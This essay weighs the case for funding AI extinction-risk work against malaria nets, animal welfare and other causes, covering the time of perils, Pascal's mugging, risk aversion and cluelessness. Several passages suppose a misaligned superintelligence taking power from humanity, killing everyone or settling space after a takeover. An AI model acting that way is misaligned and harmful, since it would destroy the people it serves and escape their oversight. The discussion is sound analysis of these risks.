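| 0.1% | 20v | 16v | 8.3v | 2.8v | 0.4v |
| 0.01% | 200v | 160v | 82v | 26.9v | 3v |

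Reducing extinction risk has very large value only if a short period of danger is followed by a very safe one. The length of the dangerous period also determines whether a higher estimate of risk strengthens the case for acting. If the danger lasts N centuries, with a risk of r in each, nearly all of the gain from cutting this century's risk by a given fraction is proportional to r(1 − r)^(N − 1), which is largest when r = 1/N. If the danger ends with this century, a higher risk always makes prevention more valuable. If it lasts five centuries, a higher risk makes prevention less valuable once it passes 20% a century, because humanity would probably die out in a later century anyway.

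One reason to expect the danger to pass is that humanity may become wiser. Carl Sagan, the astronomer who popularised the phrase "time of perils", thought the problem was that humanity's power had outgrown its wisdom, and Ord hopes that humanity will acquire virtues such as patience and unity. Thorstad finds this argument weak. Even for a country with only 5% of the world's people, uniting everyone under one government would multiply the reason to reduce the risk by at most twenty, and for China and India, which each have over 15%, by less than seven. For the hypothesis to hold, the risk itself must fall by a factor of about 200.

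Settling other planets would protect against asteroids and volcanoes, but Ord puts the total natural risk this century at only one in 10,000, compared with one in six for all existential risk. A hostile superintelligence that had taken over the Earth could presumably reach Mars. Settling other star systems might give real protection because of the distances between them, but only after many centuries. Thorstad has similar doubts about the argument that richer societies will spend enough on safety to protect themselves. His most general point is that people who expect high risk usually attribute it to powerful new technology, and later technology will be even more powerful.

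Thorstad leaves out AI, the case that matters most for a view on AI risk, noting only that it might end the current period of high risk by putting civilisation under a single entity able to manage the other risks. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, argues that superintelligence may be dangerous while people build it and much less so afterwards. This would make it mostly a step risk, a one-time danger from an advance in technology, rather than a state risk like nuclear war, which grows with the time spent exposed to it. A benevolent superintelligence with a permanent lead over its rivals might then suppress engineered pandemics and war as well. The reply gives a 5% or 10% probability that AI, space settlement or an unforeseen development will secure humanity's long-term survival.

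Even if the one-century version of the hypothesis has only a 10% probability and Thorstad's constant risk has the other 90%, the two-point cut gains about 2.1v, some twenty times what it gains if the risk is certain to stay at 20%. Nearly all of that gain comes from the less likely scenario, so this answer works only for people willing to act on it. A probability of 10% is not tiny, but a sceptic could choose a much smaller one.

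Uncertainty about the annual risk of extinction also strengthens the longtermist's case. The Stern Review, a British government report on the economics of climate change, assumed a risk of 0.1% a year. At that rate, humanity has less than a one in 22,000 chance of lasting 10,000 years. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng thinks the rate is at least ten times too high. Someone who finds 0.1% and 0.01% equally plausible should put the chance of lasting 10,000 years at about 18%, the average of nearly zero at the higher rate and 37% at the lower one.

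People who fear AI because it could overpower everyone have a better reason than most to believe in a time of perils, since an AI that strong could also prevent other catastrophes if it acted in humanity's interest. But even if humanity survives the arrival of superintelligence, rival systems held by several states or companies could keep the danger of war or engineered disease high for centuries. A single system powerful enough to end every other danger could also make a tyranny permanent.

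### How many people the future would hold

In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023), Thorstad raises several objections to the numbers themselves. One concerns Bostrom's 2013 claim that if the Earth can support 10¹⁶ future lives, lowering existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth 100 million lives. This holds only if the reduction is in the cumulative risk over the whole billion years in his example. For humanity to have even a one-in-100-million chance of lasting that long, the risk in each century has to stay below about two in a million. Nobody alive today can keep it that low for ten million centuries unless the perils end for good.

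Thorstad then turns to background risk, the chance that something else causes extinction after people have removed one danger. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie estimated the cost-effectiveness of spending $250 billion to lower the risk from engineered disease by 1%. In the most favourable of their three models, this costs between 13 cents and $5 per year of life. When Thorstad adds a total extinction risk of 20% a century, the cost rises to between $50 and $200. If the spending lowers the risk only in this century, the range becomes $250 to $1,000, compared with roughly $100 per year of life through the best global health charities. With a total risk of 1% a century, it falls to $50 or less. So a donor who believes that AI alone carries a 20% extinction risk each century for the foreseeable future should expect much less long-term benefit from preventing pandemics.

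The last objection is that longtermists count the people whom the Earth or the galaxy could support, but people may not choose to have that many children. In most rich countries women have too few children to keep the population stable, and fertility is falling elsewhere. Thorstad reports one projection in which fertility settles at 1.66 births per woman worldwide. Only another 20 to 30 billion people would then ever be born, even if nothing kills everyone first. In one model of space settlement, existential risk work beats global health only if the risk of extinction is below about 1.3% a century. If colonists stop for a thousand years to fill each planet before moving on, the threshold drops to about 0.15%.

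Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replies under Mathers's post that low fertility is unlikely to last, because groups that have more children will become a growing share of the population. He adds that some people want to create vast numbers of digital minds and hardly anyone is determined to prevent it. Thorstad doubts the first point, because fertility is falling fast even in the highest-fertility groups and children often don't share their parents' wish for large families. He accepts that the demographic trend might not apply to digital minds. A 1% chance of a galaxy full of them would outweigh the projection in any straightforward expected value calculation.

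Even under the gloomy projection, future people account for most of the years of life at stake. At 75 years each, 25 billion of them would live nearly 1.9 trillion years, while Gregory Lewis estimates that the people alive in 2018 had about 247 billion years left between them. Preventing extinction is therefore between eight and nine times as valuable if both groups count as it is if only the people alive in 2018 do. The earlier comparison with malaria prevention found that, at a risk of 1% a decade, AI safety cost about $300 per year of life. On the same assumptions, counting future people lowers that to about $35, against $60 for malaria prevention, so a donor could switch to AI safety without believing anything about space or digital minds. This comparison ignores background risk and any descendants of the children whom malaria prevention saves.

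### Surviving or doing well

The analysis so far has treated the value of the future as fixed and considered only whether humanity survives. MacAskill now argues that improving the future may matter more than ensuring survival. In a rough version of the argument, the expected value of the future is the chance of survival multiplied by how good the future would be if humanity survives. If the chance of survival is 80% and survivors would achieve 10% of what they could, the expected value is 8% of the best possible future. Making survival certain would raise it to 10%, while doubling the quality of the future would raise it to 16%.

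Whether 10% is a sensible guess depends on how value grows with resources. MacAskill raised this in March 2025, when effective altruists debated whether the next person or dollar should go to preventing extinction or to improving the futures where "we", including AI successors, survive. In Tremlett's *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (2025), he describes a peaceful, happy and free society that stays in the solar system for five billion years. Humanity could reach about 10²² stars, so if value is proportional to resources, that society achieves less than one part in 10²² of what is possible. MacAskill finds this very hard to believe. But if such a society is already close to the best, survival alone may get humanity most of the way there, and preventing extinction looks better again. He has no view of his own that he is happy with.

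Andreas Mogensen, a philosopher at Oxford, pointed out that extinction is permanent, while attempts to improve values and institutions tend to lose their effect over time. MacAskill thinks some political order is more likely to become permanent this century than humanity is to go extinct, because AI could enforce institutions indefinitely and keep rulers alive, and whoever settles a star system first may be able to hold it forever. Mogensen's instinct was that extinction is at least as likely. MacAskill also expects governments to spend heavily on preventing extinction once the danger is obvious, since their own citizens would die, but he sees no comparable source of money for making the far future go well.

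A year later Hutchinson (2026) asked *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?* Her explanations include AI systems that understand human wishes better than many people expected, AI progress that is fast enough for a few people to seize control of AI but slow enough for them to plan it, and a US government that has become less respectful of the separation of powers. She also suspects social causes, such as people being drawn to a worry that more people find plausible, so she doesn't know how far to follow the trend. In a poll MacAskill ran at a conference in February 2026, AI-enabled concentration of human power ranked first among priorities, misaligned AI second and pandemics fifth, though only 16 people answered. He estimates that effective altruists and the AI safety community still put 10 to 100 times as much money and labour into AI safety as into work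 on concentration of power.

In a comment under Hutchinson's post, MacAskill gives a less than 1% chance that an event by 2100 will stop life from Earth ever reaching the stars, and a more than 50% chance that one will meaningfully change the long-term value of civilisation. Even so, the two kinds of event would be about equally important if a typical event of the second kind changed the value of the future by 1%. Another commenter, Ben Millwood, notes that Hutchinson's argument that extinction is the one lasting event itself depends on the time of perils. If there is no such period, preventing extinction now only delays it. And if space settlement makes humanity safe, it could protect bad institutions just as well.

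### Bad futures and AI successors

All of these calculations assume that v is positive. If the average future century contains more suffering than happiness, the formulas still work, but the signs change and a long safe future becomes the worst outcome in the table. JKM (2026), in *Longtermist EA's Hidden Human Bias*, guesses that humanity has done more harm than good so far because of factory farming, and worries that survivors could spread it to other planets or create digital minds that suffer. *An epistemic critique of longtermism* makes the more modest claim that nobody has properly justified assuming the future will be positive.

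Doubt about whether the future will be good or bad reduces the expected value of survival but may not eliminate it. If there is a 60% chance that the future is good and a 40% chance that it is equally bad, its expected value is a fifth of what it would be if a good future were certain. Survivors could also change course, which is some reason to prevent extinction, though a weaker one if a bad political order could become permanent. Someone who is unsure about the future can still oppose extinction because it would harm people now alive.

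MacAskill's figure of less than 1% is low mainly because he counts AI as a continuation of life from Earth, and he thinks that in essentially every scenario where AI takes power from humanity, it goes on to settle space. He also thinks that humans would more likely than not still exist after 2100 in such a scenario, with a probability of perhaps 80%, because keeping them alive would take a tiny fraction of the solar system's resources and the AI would need only a slight reason to do it. Others in the thread disagreed, and one called human extinction the most likely result.

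If AI successors had lives as good as human ones, an AI that killed everyone would end eight billion lives, but the future would still contain good lives. The person-affecting case against it would be just as strong, while the part of the impersonal case that rests on the vast value of the future would depend on what the AI valued. In Tremlett's symposium, however, Greg Colbourn, who campaigns for a halt to AI development, put the chance that misaligned superintelligence wipes out the biosphere this century at about 90% without a global moratorium, and thought its successors would probably not matter morally. David Manheim, another participant, argued that nobody knows how to create sentience, so an AI that takes over would most likely not be sentient.

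The question of machine consciousness, even if unresolved, affects AI and pandemics differently. Someone who sees a 50% chance that AI successors would be worth as much as human descendants, and a 50% chance that they would be worth nothing, should halve their estimate of the long-term loss from extinction by AI. An engineered pandemic that killed everyone before such systems existed would leave no successors unless intelligence evolved again. MacAskill thinks it probably would, but Mogensen doubts it and suggests that a pandemic may be the main way intelligent life from Earth could end.

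## Small chances of making a difference, risk aversion and doubtful estimates

If humanity could have trillions of descendants, even a tiny chance of preventing its extinction has enormous expected value. Critics call this reasoning a Pascal's mugging, after a thought experiment that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky devised in 2007. In Nick Bostrom's version, a stranger asks a passer-by for his wallet and promises an astronomical reward. The passer-by thinks the stranger is almost certainly lying, but if the promised reward is large enough, its expected value is still greater than the wallet's. Handing over the wallet seems absurd, so perhaps people shouldn't make decisions by multiplying tiny probabilities by vast values.

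A common reply is that the chance of AI killing everyone isn't tiny. *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* reports that people who work in AI safety put the chance of extinction within a decade at figures such as 10%, 20% or 50%. But Thornley (2026), in *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high*, argues that this reply uses the wrong probability, because what matters is the chance that acting makes a difference. Suppose God will toss a coin to decide whether everyone goes to heaven or hell, and a stranger offers to ensure the result is heaven in exchange for a passer-by's wallet. The chance of hell is 50%, but the passer-by should still keep the wallet, because the stranger almost certainly has no power over the coin.

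The risk of extinction from AI can be far higher than the chance that one person's work prevents it. Suppose the risk is 10%, and 10,000 people working on safety would together lower it to 9%. On average, each of them lowers it by one in a million. With eight billion people alive, each career saves 8,000 lives in expectation, even without counting future generations. Someone who instead gives $20,000 a year to malaria charities for 40 years saves about 160 lives, at $5,000 each. The safety career saves 50 times as many lives in expectation, but it will almost certainly save nobody.

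People routinely act on chances this small. *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* proposes one in a million as a cautious threshold, above which worries about Pascal's mugging shouldn't arise. Pilots train for engine failures, which happen about once in 400,000 flight hours and hardly ever cause a fatal crash. Astronomers search for asteroids big enough to end civilisation, although the chance of one hitting the Earth is perhaps one in a million per century. Voters in large elections have a similarly small chance of casting the decisive vote. Voting takes only an hour, but safety engineers spend whole careers slightly reducing the risk of rare disasters.

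A comment under that post suggests that the source of a probability matters more than its size. If careful observation of the sky showed that a new telescope had a one in a trillion chance of averting extinction, a government could trust that number, whereas a made-up number could be wrong by many orders of magnitude. The one-in-a-million estimate above multiplies two guesses, about how much the whole field achieves and how many people share the credit, so this doubt applies to AI safety even if the Pascal's mugging objection doesn't.

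The charge is weakest against governments because, as commenters under Thornley's post point out, a whole country has a much larger chance of reducing the risk than any one person does. The same is true of groups of donors or researchers. If all 10,000 people in the example decline to help because each has too small a chance of making a difference, together they give up a one-percentage-point reduction in risk, which would save 80 million lives in expectation.

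### Every rule for tiny chances has a cost

Some longtermist arguments do rely on chances far below one in a million. In *Summary*, Harris describes a choice between two ways to donate £1,500. One charity distributes mosquito nets and will probably save a life. The other aims to simulate brains on computers so that valuable life could continue indefinitely, which is probably physically impossible. If the second charity's success would be good enough, donating to it has the higher expected value. Philosophers call a view fanatical if it always ranks a tiny chance of a large enough good above a modest good that is certain.

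Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* accepts this implication on the grounds that the alternatives are worse. One alternative is to ignore very small probabilities, as the philosopher Bradley Monton recommends. If the threshold is one in a million, a 1.01 in a million chance of saving a billion people counts in full and a 0.99 in a million chance counts for nothing. A programme with a one in 1,000 chance of success would also count for nothing if someone divided it into 2,000 equal grants, because each grant's chance would fall below the threshold.

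Another option is to put a ceiling on total value, so that each further good adds less than the one before. The value of helping people today then depends on how much good there has already been, so a donor might have to study how happy the ancient Egyptians were before choosing a charity.

Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas show that every view about how to weigh small chances has some implausible consequence. In their example, someone starts with one unit of good for certain and is offered a series of trades, each of which multiplies the good by ten and leaves 99% of the previous chance of getting it. Every trade looks attractive, but after 2,000 of them the chance of getting anything is about two in a billion. Making all the trades is reckless, while stopping at some point is timid, because it means refusing a tenfold gain to avoid a tiny increase in risk. The only other option is to say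 that each trade is an improvement but the last position is no better than the first, which means rejecting the principle that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

A donor can reject fanaticism and still fund AI safety. Monton would ignore only chances far below one in a trillion. Petra Kosonen argues that rules for discounting small probabilities don't undermine longtermism, partly because people need to consider what they achieve together. Such rules most threaten arguments that multiply a one-in-a-quadrillion chance of making a difference by a galaxy full of people.

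### When caution favours extinction

Maximising expected value also ignores how people feel about risk. Many would rather have 30 extra years of healthy life for certain than a coin toss for 100 years or none, although the coin toss is worth 50 years on average. The philosopher Lara Buchak developed a rule that permits this preference. It starts from the value of the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, multiplied by a weight that depends on the probability of doing at least that well. The weight equals that probability for a risk-neutral person and is smaller for a risk-averse person, for example the probability squared.

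Suppose extinction is worth 0, and survival leads to a future worth +10 with probability 0.9 or −50 with probability 0.1. The good future is 60 better than the bad one, so

expected value = −50 + 0.9 × 60 = +4

risk-averse value = −50 + 0.9² × 60 = −1.4

The risk-neutral person wants humanity to survive and the risk-averse one prefers extinction, even though they agree on every probability and value. Their disagreement depends on the numbers, however. If the bad future had a 5% chance, the risk-averse value would also be about +4.

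Pettigrew (2022) makes this argument against longtermism in more detail in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it*. In his model, there is a 1% chance of extinction this century, a one in 100,000 chance of a billion very happy years, and a one in ten million chance of a billion miserable years. Otherwise the future is middling. The miserable future is as bad as the happy one is good. A donation that lowers the chance of extinction by one in 100,000 makes all the other futures proportionally more likely. In expectation, it adds about a billion years of very happy life.

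Squaring the probabilities reverses this. The happy future's weight drops from one in 100,000 to one in ten billion, while the miserable future's weight roughly doubles to two in ten million. The miserable future then has 2,000 times the weight of the happy one, so the donation makes things worse. This result depends heavily on the probability of a very good future in the model. If the happy future has more than about a 1% chance and the miserable one remains a hundred times less likely, squaring no longer favours extinction. Longtermists who expect a surviving humanity to do very well can therefore be quite risk-averse without reaching Pettigrew's conclusion.

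Pettigrew doesn't advocate extinction. He expects many readers to conclude that something is wrong with how longtermists value outcomes, and he stays neutral on that. He also has to explain why moral choices should be risk-averse. One of his suggestions is that people should follow the combined risk attitudes of everyone their choice affects, with extra weight for the cautious. He compares this to a lead hiker who turns back in bad weather because some of the others in the group would want to.

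Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, offer a more natural explanation of why turning back seems right: most people object to exposing others to serious harm without their consent. They also argue that Pettigrew's suggestion fails for future people, because present choices affect who will exist and how cautious they will be. Suppose a couple can have a child now or a different child later. The first child would have an even chance of a very happy or very unhappy life and would grow up cautious. The second would certainly have a merely satisfying life and would grow up bold. The cautious child's attitude favours the safe option of having the second child, while the bold child's favours the gamble of having the first, so whichever child the couple has, that child's attitude implies that they chose wrongly.

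Their most practical objection is that even someone desperate to avoid a miserable future has better options than extinction. Preventing permanent totalitarianism, for instance, makes misery less likely and leaves good futures open. For the same reduction in the risk of misery, this is better than extinction at any level of risk aversion. Attempts to hasten extinction could also backfire, because too few people would go along voluntarily and violent attempts could leave survivors in the kind of world Pettigrew fears.

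### Wanting to be the one who helped

A donor who chooses malaria nets over AI safety is usually worried that the money will achieve nothing. This worry reflects difference-making risk aversion, or caution about the difference a donation makes rather than about how the world turns out. In the earlier example, the malaria donor almost certainly saves many people, while the safety researcher almost certainly saves nobody. If we reflect this aversion by squaring the researcher's one in a million chance of saving eight billion lives, the research counts as saving 0.008 of a life, compared with about 160 lives for the malaria donor.

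Hilary Greaves and colleagues object that a benevolent person wants the world to be better and shouldn't mind who makes it so. Caring about one's own contribution can lead to strange choices. Suppose a coin toss will leave the world with 0 units of good on heads and 10 on tails. An intervention would change this to 11 on heads and 0 on tails. The world would still have an even chance of the better outcome, which would now be worth 11 units instead of 10, so everyone who cares only about how good the world is should want the intervention, however cautious they are. But it makes the world either 11 units better or 10 units worse, and a donor who hates doing harm may refuse to fund it. Someone could reply that people have special responsibility for harm they cause, as doctors do. That responsibility is a much weaker reason to avoid projects that may achieve nothing than to avoid projects that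 may backfire.

In 2023, Rethink Priorities' *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization* compared causes under several kinds of risk aversion. In its estimates, if preventing a catastrophe protects 10,000 to 100,000 years of future, existential risk projects are 5 to 100 times as cost-effective in expectation as the best animal welfare projects. If it protects only 100 to 1,000 years, the two are about equally cost-effective.

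Even slight difference-making risk aversion made the riskier existential risk project worse than doing nothing. A safer project, with a higher chance of working and less chance of backfiring, was still better than doing nothing under slight aversion, but not under moderate aversion. For scale, a risk-neutral person choosing between saving ten people for certain and a chance of saving 1,000 would take the chance if it were above 1%. According to one of the models, someone who insists on 3% shouldn't fund any of the existential risk projects. Campaigns to free hens from cages did well under almost every kind of risk aversion. Based on the organisation's estimates of how much hens can suffer, they also averted more than ten times as much suffering per dollar as malaria nets.

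In this model, aversion to bad outcomes had the opposite effect from the one Pettigrew describes, and existential risk work still ranked first. This is because the model's bad outcomes include the loss of humanity's future but not a long and miserable future. A donor who wants to avoid the worst outcome therefore has to specify whether that means extinction or something that could happen to survivors.

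Rethink Priorities' *How the Donor Compass model works* gives a newer example, from a 2026 tool for donors. One scenario divides $10 million according to a view that counts only humans but includes the far future. With no risk aversion, a biosecurity fund gets all the money. With risk aversion, the model discounts the most optimistic results for each fund, starting at the top 2.5%, and ignores the top 0.1%. GiveWell's score hardly changes, from 20,024 to 19,796, but the AI fund's score goes from 1.1 × 10³⁰ to −2.7 × 10³¹. GiveWell then gets the whole $10 million.

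The AI fund's score fell by about 26 times its original size. Its positive score must therefore have been a small difference between much larger possible benefits and harms, and a modest change to either could make the score negative. Rethink Priorities' *Methodology* now separates distrust of extreme simulations from risk aversion, which seems right, because a donor may be willing to gamble and still doubt the simulation. Better evidence could remove that doubt without changing the donor's attitude to risk. The organisation admits that the 2.5% cut-off is a judgement call and that a different cut-off would have changed the results.

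### Estimates nobody can defend

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2024 that estimates of AI extinction risk are too unreliable to inform policy. Insurers can work out the chance of a car accident from past accidents, and astronomers can calculate an asteroid's path from well-tested physics. Extinction by AI has no comparable record or theory, so the estimates rest on personal judgement.

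A forecaster's record on other questions is of limited help, because testing skill at judging small probabilities takes a great many questions. Suppose someone gives a 1% chance to each of 100 unrelated events. The chance that none of them happens is 37% if 1% is right, and 90% if the true figure is 0.1%. Seeing none of them happen would therefore barely distinguish a good forecaster from one whose estimates are ten times too high.

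Estimating how much a grant reduces the risk is harder still. *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions* reviews ways to do it and rates randomised trials as impossible. It recommends estimating intermediate outputs instead. A funder can then compare research groups, but still can't say how many lives each will save.

Deciding whether to fund a programme implies a judgement about how much it would reduce risk, even if nobody puts a number on it. In the cautious version of Shulman and Thornley's calculation, which counts only living Americans, a $400 billion programme breaks even if it lowers the risk of catastrophe by about 0.08 percentage points. A government that rejects the programme for lack of evidence acts as it would if it were sure the reduction would be smaller. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that governments have other grounds for refusing, such as a duty to justify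 restrictions with reasons that citizens can accept even if they don't share a forecaster's hunch. That answer is reasonable for bans but weaker for research budgets.

The implied number is also only a threshold, which can make agreement easier. People who disagree widely about the size of the risk could all support a US programme of $10 billion over a decade if they think it would lower the risk by at least three in a million. They would have to resolve much more of their disagreement before spending $3 trillion.

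### Precaution and resilience

Some people think unreliable estimates are a reason for more caution. Under the precautionary principle, a lack of certainty does not justify delaying action against serious or irreversible harm. Maximin, a stricter rule, is to choose the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. If superintelligence could kill everyone and the worst result of not building it is continued poverty and disease, maximin rules out building it.

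But humanity could also go extinct without superintelligence, for example in a pandemic that AI might have stopped. The worst outcome is then the same whether or not we build superintelligence, so maximin doesn't favor either option. Maximin also makes the mugging problem worse. Because it ignores probabilities, it requires handing your wallet to a stranger who threatens something terrible enough, even if you don't believe him.

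The philosopher Stephen Gardiner defends maximin only when people lack reliable probabilities, face realistic threats that they find unacceptable, and care relatively little about gains beyond what the safe option guarantees. Extinction from AI arguably meets the first two conditions. The third is doubtful, because someone with a fatal illness may care a great deal about a cure that AI could bring sooner.

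Kapoor and Narayanan, with Rishi Bommasani, proposed a different response in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* in November 2026. They expect AI to be transformative and to keep improving quickly, but think its effects will depend more on how quickly people and institutions change. They call for institutional reform and describe society's resilience, meaning its ability to withstand failures and recover from them, as the most neglected defence against AI risks. Secure software and good defences against pandemics, for example, would be useful whether the risk of extinction from AI is 0.01% or 10%, because hackers and natural diseases exist anyway.

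This makes resilience attractive to governments whose advisers disagree, but its value depends on how AI goes wrong. Better protective equipment could save many lives if someone used AI to design a virus, but it would do much less against the kind of takeover Paul Christiano warns of, which people couldn't stop. A government that relies on resilience alone is therefore betting that society will survive the first serious failure. People who expect a sudden takeover won't accept that bet, even if they welcome every measure on the list.

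### When even the sign is unknown

So far, the arguments for funding AI safety have mostly assumed that it helps on balance. In the interview with Pierson and Gibert, David Thorstad says that when existential risk projects have an effect, they often make things worse. Many AI safety researchers agree that some respected projects raise the risk, though they disagree about which ones. For example, a technique that makes models obey instructions also makes them more profitable, which may attract investment and speed up development.

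Suppose a grant has a one in a million chance of preventing extinction and a 0.9 in a million chance of causing it. The net benefit is 0.1 in a million, or 800 lives saved in expectation. But nobody can estimate either chance to within 20%, and if the chance of causing extinction is really 1.1 in a million, the grant causes 800 deaths in expectation.

Philosophers call this cluelessness, which Greaves distinguishes from everyday unpredictability. Moving a chair could change the weather next year, but there is no reason to expect better weather rather than worse, so the possibilities cancel out. With AI safety, there are specific reasons to expect both benefit and harm, and no agreed way to weigh them. A donor might then consider a range of probabilities reasonable and find that the grant is good on some of them and bad on others.

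One response is to ignore effects when we can only guess whether they are good or bad. Rethink Priorities allocates its own fund using 14 worldviews, five of which are "clueless" in this sense. These five make up 30% of the total weight and exclude all effects more than 100 years away. This removes most of the longtermist case for AI safety, but extinction within a decade would still count because it would kill people now alive.

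Malaria nets have uncertain long-run effects too, because the children they save will grow up, have children of their own and perhaps eat factory-farmed meat. A donor who funds nets instead of AI safety because the distant effects of AI safety work are unknowable is ignoring the distant effects of both, which may be reasonable but needs to be justified.

A donor may be unsure whether a project will raise or lower extinction risk in the next few years. Ignoring the far future doesn't resolve that doubt, but the donor can look for projects with fewer ways to backfire. In Rethink Priorities' 2023 models, existential risk projects that were likely to have an effect and unlikely to do harm stayed valuable even for donors averse to uncertain probabilities, while riskier ones became worse than doing nothing.

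## Whether AI makes work on other problems pointless

The comparisons so far have mostly assumed that a malaria net or a campaign against cages does as much good whatever happens with AI. Many people who expect rapid AI progress doubt this, because they see little reason to buy nets if AI will soon either cure malaria or kill everyone.

AI undercuts another cause if it makes work there achieve less, whereas AI work outweighs another cause if it does more good, even though the other work achieves as much as ever. Either could persuade a donor to switch, but the size of the risk affects them very differently. On the earlier estimates for people now alive, AI safety outweighs malaria prevention if the extinction risk is 10% a decade, but not if it is 1%. Yet a 10% risk hardly undercuts malaria prevention, because a saved child has one chance in ten of dying early along with everyone else, which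 raises the cost of saving a year of life from about $60 to at most $67.

Hayley Clatterbuck and her colleagues at the research organisation Rethink Priorities examined the claim that AI makes work on other causes useless or nearly useless. They deliberately set aside the separate claim that AI matters more than other causes. People defend the first claim with three separate arguments, which are that AI will kill everyone, that it will solve the other problems, and that it will change so much that it is better to wait.

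### If AI kills everyone

Suppose there is a 10% chance that AI kills everyone in ten years' time, and a child saved from malaria today would otherwise live for another 60 years. The child then has a 90% chance of living all 60 years and a 10% chance of living only ten. The risk reduces the expected value of saving the child by 10% × 50/60, or about 8%. Even if extinction in ten years were 90% likely, a quarter of the value would remain.

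A full-scale nuclear war would also wipe out much of the good that charities do today, yet hardly anyone concludes that all other work should stop until nuclear weapons are gone. AI may differ because the risk is higher, the destruction would be more complete, and people can still influence the technology while it is being developed. These are good reasons to work on AI, but they mostly show that this work may matter more than work on other causes.

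Some AI disasters would leave survivors. If AI made a dictatorship permanent or helped factory farming expand enormously, earlier work on democratic institutions or animal welfare could matter more than it would have without AI, as long as that work made such an outcome less likely.

### If AI solves the problem

The optimistic argument assumes that superintelligence will arrive soon and do what people intend. It also assumes that superintelligence can eradicate malaria or replace factory farms, that somebody directs it to do so, and that the solution reaches everyone so quickly that today's work makes little difference.

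For work that saves lives, the last premise is the weakest. A cure found in 2031 can't help a child who died in 2027. If AI also brings wealth and longer lives, saving a child who lives to see them does more good, so a good outcome with AI could make malaria nets more valuable.

Inventing a treatment also doesn't ensure that people receive it. Excellent HIV drugs exist, but political changes in the United States removed much of the money and infrastructure that delivered them. Coefficient Giving, a large grant-maker, describes a similar problem in its 2026 *Request for Proposals* for work on global health under transformative AI, meaning AI that drastically changes the economy and society. Such AI could compress decades of biological discovery into a few years while doing much less to speed up clinical trials, regulatory review and manufacturing. Poor countries would then need the capacity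 to test, approve and distribute a large number of new treatments, which takes years to build.

AI is most likely to solve problems that mainly require invention and that nobody has an interest in preserving. Meat companies can use AI to cut their costs and lobby governments, while no industry will use it to keep malaria from being eliminated. Some research also depends on facts that nobody has collected. For example, paying people to count farmed chickens with inflamed feet may remain cheaper than installing sensors in every shed, at least for a while.

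A common rejoinder to the claim that AI will solve everything is that it will solve AI safety too, so safety researchers should also stop. This applies to safety research that slightly earlier, trustworthy systems could do better and before it is needed. But people still have to do other safety research, because the claim assumes an AI that does what people intend.

### If it is better to wait

Someone who expects neither utopia nor extinction may still think that AI will change laws, prices and politics so much that today's plans will be obsolete. On this view, donors should save their money until they can see how the world has changed.

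*TAI-driven clean meat won't solve the problem* (2026) makes a version of this argument for farmed animals. It estimates a greater than 20% chance that, within about 15 years, AI will show how to make cultured meat, grown from animal cells, that matches ordinary meat on price, taste and convenience. Work to end factory farming might then be two to five times as cost-effective as it is now, and perhaps up to ten times. The paper therefore argues that the movement should invest now and spend more later.

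A 20% chance of a fivefold improvement and an 80% chance of none is an average improvement of 1.8 times. Over 15 years that adds about 4% a year to whatever the money earns, which is a decent reason to wait. But if there is also a 20% chance that the money will be useless by then, because AI has already ended factory farming or taken power from humans, the average falls to 1.6. If the possible improvement is twofold instead of fivefold, the average falls to 1, so waiting gains only the ordinary return on the investment, and the animals who suffer in the meantime get no help.

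*TAI-driven clean meat won't solve the problem* favours investing in training campaigners and building organisations over saving money, because new donors may soon bring their own money but can't do these things quickly. *The future will be weirder than that*, a reply to this and similar proposals, objects that an AI able to do almost any human job would also be a better campaigner, so the movement could no longer need its staff by the time it had trained them.

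In global health, the prospect of transformative AI has encouraged a large funder to spend sooner. In July, Coefficient Giving announced in *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell's Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) that it would give that sum this year, up from an earlier commitment of $175 million. Its main reason was that it expects much more philanthropic money in future, which will use up the cheapest opportunities. Its secondary reason was that transformative AI, if people navigate it safely, could make the world massively richer and reduce the need for such giving, so it wants to spend a fixed budget faster. The two recommendations differ because, after AI transforms the world, money may do less for global health but more for animals.

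Waiting has drawbacks in every field. Experts leave when funding stops, and some knowledge will stay useful, such as whether chickens can suffer and from what. Uncertainty about the future also weakens the case for AI work, since a safety technique designed for today's models may not suit the systems that replace them. If AI is as likely to help a project as to harm it, and by a similar amount, the project's expected value doesn't change.

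### Everything through one event

All three arguments have the same structure:

1. The value of the future depends on how the arrival of advanced AI goes, and work on other causes has no significant effect of its own.
2. So the only effective thing to do is to make the arrival of AI go well.
3. Only direct work on AI, such as safety research, can do that.
4. So direct work on AI is the only effective work.

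The argument leaves out whatever happens before AI arrives. A child who survives this year, or a hen who spends it outside a cage, has already benefited.

Its first premise also assumes that AI is one event that ends in either paradise or disaster. AI may instead spread unevenly, reaching software companies quickly and hospitals in rural Congo decades later. In 1951 the philosopher Bertrand Russell predicted that, unless something unforeseeable happened, the century would end with human extinction, a return to barbarism or a single world government. None of these happened, and conventional weapons and ordinary diplomacy still mattered after the atomic bomb. Russell's mistake is weak evidence about AI, which has far more uses than a bomb, but it is a reason to give some probability to a future in which today's other projects still have effects of their own.

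The third premise is doubtful even if everything depends on AI. Systems that detect new pathogens, and agreements for sharing what they find, could help governments cooperate in an AI emergency. Animal advocates could influence the values that developers give their models. That doesn't make pandemic surveillance or animal advocacy the best way to make AI go well, and it would be a suspicious coincidence if the best way for everyone to help were the job they already have. The argument also includes no evidence that direct work on AI succeeds, and some of that work may do harm, as David Thorstad and some safety researchers argue.

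### When the benefits arrive

The timing of a project's benefits affects how much AI undercuts it. Let the hazard be the chance per year that AI ends those benefits, given that it hasn't done so yet. With a hazard h and benefits spread evenly over the next T years, the share that survives on average is

share kept = (1 − e^(−hT)) / (hT)

If the risk of extinction from AI is 10% a year, three years of benefits keep 86% of their expected value and 50 years of benefits keep about 20%. If the benefits begin only after d years, the share is also multiplied by e^(−hd), the chance that AI hasn't caused extinction by then, where h is the annual risk.

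| When the benefits come | Hazard 2% a year | 5% | 10% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
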